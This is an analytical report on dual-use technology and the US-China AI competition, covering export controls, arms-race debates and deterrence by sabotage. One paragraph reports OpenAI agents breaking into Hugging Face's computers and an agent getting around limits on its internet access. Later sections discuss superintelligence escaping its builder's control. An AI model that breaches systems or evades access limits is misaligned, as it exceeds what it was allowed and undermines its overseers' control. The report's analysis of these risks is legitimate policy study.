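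The IAEA has repeatedly concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2018 the United States let its nuclear cooperation agreement with Japan renew automatically, and Japan promised to reduce its stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador, however, told a United Nations committee in 2015 that the stockpile far exceeded Japan's legitimate needs.

3D printing, which builds up a part in layers from a digital file, may make nuclear programs harder for inspectors to check. Nuclear companies in several countries are adopting it, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration warned in 2017 that it could open new routes to nuclear weapons. A printer needs no special molds or tools, so inspectors may learn little about what a factory makes from its equipment. If an inspector found a file for printing a plutonium sphere and the company said it was for an experiment, it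 would be unclear whether the country had broken its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

3D printing could also make peaceful programs easier to recognize. Suppliers already build sensors into some industrial printers and collect large amounts of data from them. If inspectors could see this data, a state would find it harder to make forbidden parts on those printers. Alternatively, 3D printing may make little difference to the spread of nuclear weapons, because states have long been able to make simple centrifuges in ordinary workshops.

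### Space rockets and missiles

Early space programs brought scientific knowledge and prestige but little income. Many of their rockets, like the one that launched Sputnik, began as missiles. American intelligence analysts had identified the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, but they reported that the civilian and military programs used the same rockets and launch facilities. So when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

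By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles were easier to tell apart. Launchers had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, still used liquid fuel, and took off from well-known centers with a lot of equipment around them. The superpowers had meanwhile begun to put their missiles in hardened underground silos, which a space agency doesn't need because their purpose is to protect rockets from attack. An American estimate of 1971 distinguished launchers from missiles with little difficulty, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the missile talks of that decade.

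Coe and Vaynman emphasize another explanation, that better satellites made agreement possible by letting the superpowers monitor missiles more effectively on their own. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the 1971 estimate drew on physical differences between the rockets and their launch facilities, not on better cameras. The two explanations are compatible. A satellite had to be good enough to find the silos, but better pictures would have been less useful if every rocket had stood on the same kind of launch pad.

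Vaynman and Volpe's rating for rockets since 1970 fits the superpowers better than it fits newer missile powers. India first launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980, and its engineers used a stage from that rocket in the Agni missile, which they first tested in 1989. When North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, the United Nations Security Council condemned the launch for using ballistic missile technology. A country with a young program may have only one kind of large rocket, much as the Soviet Union did in 1962.

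### Does building more than civilians need look greedy?

Rivals have not always drawn the same conclusion from large surpluses. Japan had enough plutonium at home for about a hundred times as many bombs as Iran's enriched uranium could have supplied, yet Iran caused far more alarm. Iran's uranium was enriched to 60 percent, a level with almost no civilian market. American analysts likewise paid less attention to the number of Soviet rockets than to features that a space program didn't need. Rivals seem to learn more from what a state builds than from how much it builds, and a state that builds only what civilians would use can build a great deal before its purpose looks military.

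Even then, a military purpose isn't necessarily a greedy one, since a security-seeking state would also want missiles that could survive an attack.

Another explanation is that rivals judge a program's purpose by how they already feel about the country. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Japan has launched satellites on solid-fuel rockets since 1970, and solid fuel is well suited to missiles, but the Security Council has never condemned the launches. China is more suspicious of Japan's plutonium than the United States, Japan's ally, is. The United States was willing to sell Iran nuclear reactors in the 1970s, when the Shah was an American partner, but after the 1979 revolution it tried to stop others from selling them.

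Prior hostility only partly explains how states judge each other's purposes. American officials wanted controls on reprocessing in Iran even under the Shah, who was an ally. American analysts were much better at telling Soviet space launchers from missiles in 1971 than in 1962, though the Soviet Union was just as much an adversary. Hostility also depends partly on what a state does. Iran built its first large enrichment plant in secret, and an exile group exposed it in 2002, while Japan reports its plutonium every year.

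Bayes' rule also shows that two observers can respond reasonably to the same surplus and still disagree. Suppose a state that wants weapons is four times as likely to build up a surplus as one that doesn't. An ally that saw a 2 percent chance that the state wanted weapons would raise its estimate to about 8 percent. A rival that started at 40 percent would go to about 73 percent. Most of the gap comes from their starting points, but both have learned something from the surplus. Prior hostility alone would determine the rival's estimate only if that estimate stayed the same whatever the state built. American readings of Soviet rockets suggest that such estimates often change.

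Domestic politics may matter too. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries. A change of government might therefore make it possible to inspect a technology that could not be inspected before, even if the technology itself stays the same.

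### Where AI models are hardest to read

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The clues to whether a system is military may lie deep in its code, and states will hesitate to reveal that code because AI is spreading through so many of their other weapons and products. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper from OpenAI, Hickey (2024) examines foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. He agrees with Vaynman and Volpe in general but finds that the answer changes between a model's development and its use.

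| **What an outsider looks at** | **Distinguishability, according to Hickey** |
|---|---|
| **Algorithms** | Very low |
| **Data** | Low |
| **Computing power** | Low to medium |
| **Software built on the model** | Medium |
| **Hardware that the model runs or guides** | High |

Algorithms are secret, and a finished AI model fits in a fairly small file that a state could move without anyone noticing. The data used in a model's first round of training is too general to show what the model is for. The smaller set used in a second round, to adapt the model to a particular task, reveals more. A model trained on satellite pictures of missile launchers, for example, probably has a military use. But a state could use this second round of training to turn a civilian model to military use at little cost.

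Computing power is easier to see. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and water and give off heat, so satellites and other sensors may be able to detect when a state is training a big model, but they can't show what the model will do. Hickey observes that the same computers can model the climate or simulate a war.

As AI models become more general, their abilities reveal less about their purpose. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients might also help medics choose whom to treat first on a battlefield. Weapons hardware is more specialized. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defense system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but less well against longer-range ones. A state that deploys such a system shows which threats it has in mind. Better software could extend what Aegis does, but attacking distant targets would probably require hardware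 changes that others might notice.

Hickey suggests measuring how much military capability improves when civilian capability improves. If a 10 percent gain in civilian models brings a 1 percent gain in military strength, the ratio is 0.1 and rivals have little to fear from commercial progress. As the ratio approaches 1, civilian progress brings almost equal military progress. Hickey judged in 2024 that the ratio was low because the models were not reliable enough for many military tasks. He expected it to rise, and thought civilian and military models would be hardest to tell apart in science and engineering, where civilian and military users want the same general research ability.

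A state's purpose in building AI models is hardest to judge at the start, when the models are also least threatening. A rival that waits for the hardware to appear will know more about that purpose but have less time to respond. The rival also can't compare the state's computing power with a known civilian need, because nobody knows how much a civilian economy could profitably use. Rivals can make that comparison for Japan's plutonium because a reactor burns a predictable amount of fuel each year.

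## Does the AI competition between the United States and China fit the argument?

American companies are spending far more on AI than either country's military is, as one would expect of a technology with high civilian value. The two governments' conduct is harder to explain. Both describe AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, loosened the rules, then tightened them again.

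### What each motive predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to see if a single motive drove the competition.

| | **Security** | **Commerce** | **A wish to dominate** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Mostly the government | Mostly private investors | Mostly the government, even for projects that lose money |
| **If the rival slows down** | Slows down too | Carries on | Carries on and uses its lead |
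| **If profits disappear** | Carries on until it is safe | Stops building | Carries on |
| **Selling to the rival** | Blocks what would help the rival's army | Sells to anyone who pays | Blocks civilian technology too, to keep the rival weak |
| **An offer of limits that both sides can verify** | Accepts | Accepts if the limits cost little | Accepts only when behind |

Much of what the two governments do fits all three motives, since a state that wants security, profit or dominance will train engineers, speed up permits for power plants and try to stay ahead. Even the differences in the table can disappear. A frightened state that can't tell which of its rival's companies supply the army may block civilian technology, just as a greedy one would. Private funding doesn't rule out a security motive either, since a government that wants military strength has no reason to pay for what investors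 will build anyway. The clearest test would be a collapse in profits or a decision by one country to slow down, and neither has happened.

### Who pays

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results, as reported by Tom's Hardware. They spent $410 billion in 2025. In July, Amazon raised its planned spending to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

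The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026. The four companies planned to spend 54 times as much, and even a military budget four times as large would be less than a tenth of their planned spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Alphabet, which owns Google, now plans to spend $200 million about every nine hours.

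Estimates for China are older and rougher. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 to estimate that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Bank of America forecast that civilian and public investment together would reach up to 700 billion yuan (about $98 billion) in 2025, including up to 400 billion yuan from the government.

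These figures measure different things. The companies' total includes warehouses, network cables, data centers abroad and some computers used for work that has little to do with AI. Most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion was for drones, which need airframes and engines as well as software, and the figure leaves out secret programs. The Chinese military's published contracts probably leave out some of its purchases too. An army can also use commercial AI without paying for the data centers used to train it. The comparison is therefore much better evidence of who pays for AI than of who gains military strength.

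In the United States, the money comes from companies, as one would expect if the motive were commercial. In 2025, four American companies spent about four times as much as Bank of America forecast for all of China. If the United States had only wanted to match China, it could have stopped much earlier. Mearsheimer would answer that no lead is large enough to be safe, but the companies' shareholders are investing for profit rather than national security.

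In China, the government would pay more than half, according to the forecast. A rival might take heavy public spending as a sign of military aims, but a security motive, rather than a greedy one, can also explain it. American controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so Beijing pays for a domestic industry that private investors might not yet support.

### What the two governments say they want

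China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Kot reports that the plan also presents AI as a way to protect national security and make "leapfrog developments" in military capability, and that it calls for civilian and military organizations to share technology with each other.

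In August 2025 the State Council issued another plan, "AI Plus", which is mostly about using AI. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in areas ranging from scientific research to public services. Two months later the Communist Party endorsed AI Plus for the economy in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. In the chapter on defense, it called for a stronger "integrated national strategic system", the phrase that Kot says officials now often use instead of "military-civil fusion".

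The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening, where the White House describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and expects the winner to gain economic and military benefits. The paper also quotes Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, who said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, which may not do what people intend.

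Neither country's documents separate wealth from military strength, so they can't show which matters more. "Dominance" might mean selling the most software or being able to coerce other countries. A Chinese official can't rule out the second meaning and has to plan for it.

The goals differ in whether both countries can reach them. Only one country can be the world's main center of innovation or dominate the field, so a government pursuing either goal has no fixed level at which to stop. China can meet its adoption targets whatever the United States does. These targets look more like a plan for economic growth than a response to a threat, although a wider civilian industry would also give the Chinese army more to draw on.

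### Why Washington finds Chinese companies hard to read

Kot argues that the difficulty of telling military from civilian uses depends on the country as well as the technology. The United States worries much less about Taiwan's advanced chip industry than about China's, even though Taiwan's is stronger.

Kot identifies two features of a country that make it hard for outsiders to tell whether its technology will be put to military use. One is the state's power over private companies, which it may exercise through ownership, cheap loans, party organizations inside firms or "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights. The other is cooperation between civilian industry and the armed forces. If both are extensive, an outsider who knows that a company makes civilian software still can't be sure that the armed forces won't get it.

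Civilian and military work in China appeared to become easier to tell apart in the 1990s, when the government turned many state enterprises into corporations and gave private business more room. Under Xi Jinping, they became harder to tell apart. The Chinese army opened a website for defense contracts in January 2015, which helped civilian firms find military work, and China made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016.

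Kot's evidence of actual cooperation is mixed. According to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. But among the 273 known suppliers in the study of AI contracts from 2020, 60.8 percent were private technology companies, most of them small and two thirds founded since 2010. An American exporter who sold to a random Chinese technology company would therefore probably not be supplying the military, but a young private company could well be a military supplier.

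### From embargo to Entity List

Kot traces how these doubts entered American trade policy. After China joined the Korean War, the United States imposed an embargo and largely kept it until 1971, on the assumption that even civilian trade would help the Chinese army. In the 1980s, the United States wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, so it was willing to supply both civilian and military buyers, and it sold China torpedoes, artillery radar and equipment for making shells. Whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military hardly mattered in the 1950s or the 1980s.

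The distinction became important after 1989, when the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests and the United States stopped selling arms to China. American companies still wanted to sell to Chinese customers, and foreign competitors were ready to replace any company that couldn't. Washington settled on selling dual-use goods to civilians and refusing them to the military. Under rules from 1996, a civilian buyer in China could import, without a license, a computer more than three times as powerful as a military buyer could. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved controlled dual-use technology, and 97.9 percent of it shipped without a license.

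The Entity List, which the Commerce Department started in 1997, names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods. By April 2025 it included 1,065 Chinese entities, second only to Russia's 1,083. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185. The number of Chinese entities grew almost sixfold after Washington added the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019. The percentages below are calculated from Kot's counts of Chinese entities by reason for listing.

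| **Reason for listing** | **May 2019** | **March 2025** |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use in China** | 132 (73%) | 712 (67%) |
| **Diversion of goods to Russia** | 2 (1%) | 132 (12%) |
| **Diversion of goods elsewhere** | 48 (26%) | 139 (13%) |
| **Human rights** | 0 | 76 (7%) |

Military use accounts for 580 of the 877 additions, which supports Kot's account. But its share of the list fell slightly, because Washington was also listing Chinese companies for other reasons, some connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and repression in Xinjiang. Without the Russia and human rights listings, which were rare in 2019, the military share rose instead, from 73 to 84 percent. The counts therefore can't show whether the blurred line between civilian and military technology in China or generally worse relations did more to lengthen the list.

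A long list is also ambiguous evidence that Washington can't tell military suppliers from other Chinese companies, because officials have to identify a supplier before they can name it. But they sometimes misidentify companies or can't prove their case in public. The phone maker Xiaomi sued over being put on a separate Pentagon list, and the Pentagon removed the company. Giving up on lists and restricting a whole country would be better evidence for Kot's claim, and the United States took a large step in that direction in October 2022.

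Kot acknowledges the limits of the thesis, which studies one country's policy toward one rival. Hostility might explain both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies are all connected to the army. Separating the two explanations would require two periods with equal hostility but different degrees of distinguishability, and Kot doubts that such periods exist.

The thesis also leaves out how Chinese officials see American technology. Kot suggests that Chinese strategists have long seen American industry and the Pentagon as closely integrated and have tried to copy that integration. They have had more reason to think so since February 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A Chinese official could conclude that American companies are independent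 enough to refuse their government, or that the government will punish them if they do.

### The chip controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, whoever the buyer was. It gave military reasons, including the use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, denied that the aim was to cut economic ties. Critics thought the damage to China's economy was out of proportion to the military concern. But if Washington could not tell which chips would reach China's military, it would have had to block civilian buyers too. The breadth of the controls therefore doesn't show whether the motive was military or economic.

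The rules have since changed repeatedly (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). In 2023 the department extended the controls to chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed to fall just below the original limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide license requirement, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In September 2025 a new rule extended the Entity List to companies owned by those already on it, but within weeks the government suspended the rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China postponed its own limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

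In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best, and said that the United States would take 25 percent of the revenue. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced new terms requiring exporters of certain chips to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that the Chinese recipient had adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product (Federal Register, 2026). By the end of May the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, Reuters reports, though not all may have been delivered.

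Chinese companies had other ways to obtain computing power. Guidance of May 31, 2026, clarified that the license requirement covers foreign offices and subsidiaries of companies based in China, according to trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). American prosecutors had charged three people in March with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags*, an industry analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

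On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a license to sell chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, or about 330 of its more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with exceptions for American companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* mentions another exception, for systems that recommend products or posts to users of online stores and social media. That exception preserves a little of the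 old distinction between civilian and military uses, but a company training a general-purpose model can't use it.

Kot finished the thesis in May 2025, too early to test it against these changes. On Kot's account, controls should loosen when Chinese companies become easier to assess, but they loosened in December 2025 without any sign that this had happened. Security alone does not easily explain why Washington approved 900,000 chips for China and then restricted foreign data centers that offered Chinese customers the equivalent of 750 chips. Commerce and bargaining explain the approvals better. A wish to keep China weak explains them worst, unless Washington hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

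### How each side reads the controls

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years. According to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese industry.

Some people on both sides attributed the rule's timing to domestic politics. Days before the rule appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a controversy connected with a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips, though he was back by early December. He had been the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House,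 said the controversy had driven the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, blamed political pressure and power struggles between departments.

Beijing has less to fear from a measure that came from a dispute within Washington than from one that reflects a settled plan. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Chinese officials saw divisions in the administration behind the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug two days after the curbs appeared. But China also threatened countermeasures, so it was not relying only on its view that the administration was divided.

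### Is it an arms race?

People who debate whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race often define the term differently. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of competition between their armed forces, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and concluded that there was no arms race.

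The figures have changed since then. In January 2026 Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, about 50 percent more than the year before. That increase would be abnormal by Wallace's standard, but AI would account for only a small part of it, and China's official defense budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year. The four American companies plan to raise their capital spending by 77 percent in one year, which easily meets the standard for growth. But this spending doesn't meet the rest of the definition, because it isn't military and competition between armies didn't cause it. Spending on AI is thus growing at the rate of an arms race, but most of the growth is commercial.

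The profits from AI can pay for the computers, but Scharre argued that both states could still end up worse off, even if neither gave up any civilian goods to compete. He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma. Each state might automate its forces to keep up with the other's speed until wars moved too fast for leaders to control. Each might also put AI into service before testing it properly. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

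Kot accepts Scharre's point about military budgets but keeps "arms race" as a metaphor for states that compete because they fear falling behind. Critics object that the term ignores the international community of researchers who build AI together. Kot replies that governments decide how open that community can be, as the export controls show.

Arbel and Tokson reject even the broader use. They argue that a race has a finish line, and that AI has none unless one country conquers or permanently disables the other. They also argue that leads don't last, because competitors copy what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge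 that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. They also warn that talk of a race can bring one about, because each country takes the other's investment as proof of hostile plans.

In *AI Race*, a reply to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, Prasad and Welch agree that the race has no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion, that a country has to stay ahead the whole time. They worry that China might see a brief period of parity as its best chance to attack Taiwan, before the United States pulled ahead again. They also point out that Allied factories decided the Second World War although Germany and Japan had the better forces at the start, so a civilian lead in AI could matter in a long war.

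The disagreement is largely about how much a lead of a few months is worth. If armies could use a new model at once, even a short lead might tempt a government to attack. If adoption takes years, as it did with electricity, a four-month lead is worth little in battle. Slow adoption would therefore support Arbel and Tokson on the danger of a sudden attack. Prasad and Welch's point about factories concerns a lead that lasts for years, so a four-month gap between two models doesn't refute it.

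### What happened when companies asked to slow down

In September 2026 some of the people building AI asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

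If companies hurry mainly because their competitors do, we would expect them to call for a slowdown but refuse to slow down first. Anthropic had already moved in that direction in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Calls for a slowdown could also be self-interested, since leading companies would gain if everyone stopped where they were. That doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which made his warning a costly signal of his own views, though not of the company's.

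OpenAI paused some work when its own systems caused trouble. In July, its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then interrupted part of its training for two weeks. It stopped more work in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October. A government that considered every month's lead vital to its defense would have had reason to press OpenAI to resume. Trump's reported objections were to guardrails and a general slowdown, not to these pauses.

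Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which sets no limit on how fast the companies build. The companies could not coordinate a slowdown without trusting their competitors, including those in China, and the US government declined to coordinate one for them.

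Washington's refusal to slow down at home could come from fear of China, hopes for economic growth or a dislike of regulation. Hopes for growth can't fully explain it, because less than two months later Washington gave up sales through the November chip rule to hold China back. Either a frightened state or a greedy one might do that. The capital spending figures can't show whether the calls had any effect, since Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans before Amodei wrote.

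If Beijing or Washington offered to limit both countries' computing power, with inspections, the other's response would reveal more about its motives. Neither government is known to have made such an offer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but either state could keep that promise without giving up any data centers.

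## What changes if advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. If advanced AI could provide such a lead, a state that built AI only for profit could still threaten its rivals' survival, and they would have reason to stop it before it gained that lead.

In the earlier model, a small shortfall in capability posed only a small danger, so the rival in Case 3 could accept having 24 units to the first state's 32. Suppose instead that a state with 1.3 times its rival's capability could disarm it. The first state has 1.33 times as much, so a commercial investment has given it a decisive advantage. One more unit would have kept the rival safe. If the rival didn't know the exact threshold, it would want many more units, or it might attack the first state's data centers.

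*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how realistic this danger is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people.

### Why peaceful motives would not be enough

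*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger other states whether or not its builder could control it. It could escape control and harm everyone, whatever the builder's motives, or stay under control and let the builder dictate to everyone else.

A rival that trusted the builder not to use a decisive advantage against it would have to keep trusting it indefinitely, because even a peaceful government may give way to a greedy one. If the builder had an ordinary lead, the rival could wait for signs of such a change and then arm, but if the lead were decisive, arming at that point would be too late.

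A state that builds advanced AI for security might also use its advantage because it fears losing it. Karl Mueller, who has long studied preventive attack for RAND, points out that a state with AGI might attack its competitors to keep them from catching up. Offensive realists would expect much the same of any great power. A rival could therefore feel unsafe even if it correctly believed that the builder was seeking security.

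### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let the state overcome its rivals' nuclear forces too.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one state a decisive advantage. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. A state might start by spying on a project, then have insiders tamper with its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that the project's data center depends on, and finally bomb the data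 center itself.

A state building such an AI would find it hard to protect the project. Putting a huge data center underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states can already stop one another from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI, and that none will try once all of them understand this.

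The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists. The saboteur must therefore predict which project will produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centers that only serve consumers, and suggest inspections to identify them. But a company may train a model for its customers and then use it to speed up its own research. A government that doesn't want to act too late may therefore have to act on suspicion and risk attacking an ordinary business.

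Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. Each side must know that the other is ready to sabotage its projects, yet Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs. If one side blames a failed training run on faulty software, it will probably try again.

Mueller is less sure that sabotage would be easy, at least against the United States, because its AI industry is large and varied. If an attack only delayed one company by a few weeks, the country might still expect to win the race. The government would also find it difficult to keep the industry vulnerable on purpose to reassure China, since private companies own most of it.

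### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticize proposals for an American project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence first. For the sake of argument, they accept the proposals' assumptions that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

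They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. The builder could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had come, or thought it could win the race itself. The builder might also lose control of the system. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home.

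Katzke and Futerman therefore think the race is a trust dilemma, although many people treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

race alone > both restrain > both race > restrain alone.

In a trust dilemma, the order is

both restrain > race alone > both race > restrain alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival races, so trusting the rival doesn't remove the incentive to race. In a trust dilemma, a state races only if it thinks its rival is too likely to race for holding back to be worth the risk.

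Katzke and Futerman give payoffs of 10 if both states restrain themselves, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the order here is the one their argument requires. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A state therefore holds back if

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/9.

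A state will hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

The value of racing alone depends on how dangerous the race is and how much the winner gains. Suppose a state thinks it has a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, and so about a 73 percent chance of avoiding all of them, and that it values failure at 0. A security-seeking state might value victory at 11, only slightly more than it values living safely beside a rival. Racing alone is then worth about 8 to it, so it prefers mutual restraint. A greedy state that valued victory at 20 would get about 14.6 from racing alone, and would race even if it were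 sure its rival would not.

An optimistic security-seeking state could make the same choice. If it put its chance of avoiding all three dangers at 95 percent, it would value racing alone at 10.45. One state may therefore face a trust dilemma while the other faces a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule out part of this problem by assuming that states want survival more than expansion.

AI's civilian value makes a trust dilemma less likely. Katzke and Futerman expect that states could give up superintelligence and keep ordinary commercial AI, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers and would be easy to spot. They acknowledge that new training methods could change this. But companies already build enormous data centers for their customers, and Miles Brundage doubts that an outsider could tell civilian from military computing by external signs alone.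 If restraint also meant giving up commercial income, the value of mutual restraint might fall from 10 to 7. The security-seeking state would then prefer racing alone, which it values at 8, and would face a prisoner's dilemma even though it still had no wish to expand.

### Would nuclear weapons still be enough?

James Fearon, whose models of arming appear earlier in this report, thinks AI is unlikely to give any state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. For that, AI would have to let the state destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

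To destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, then hit them almost simultaneously. It could never rehearse such an attack under real conditions. If it had 200 targets and an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. Even with a 99.9 percent chance for each target, at least one would survive about 18 percent of the time. The defender could make the task harder by adding decoys and moving its weapons at random.

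Missile defense would be similarly difficult. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities much as criminals smuggle drugs. The desperate state could also keep its weapons disconnected from outside networks to guard against hackers.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though it has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Economic growth from AI would not let a rival conquer such a country, and the country could answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. A secure arsenal would therefore still meet the core of a state's security requirement. In the model, each of the rival's units adds half a unit to that requirement, but this amount would shrink toward zero, as it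 does for Jervis's two states with missiles on submarines.

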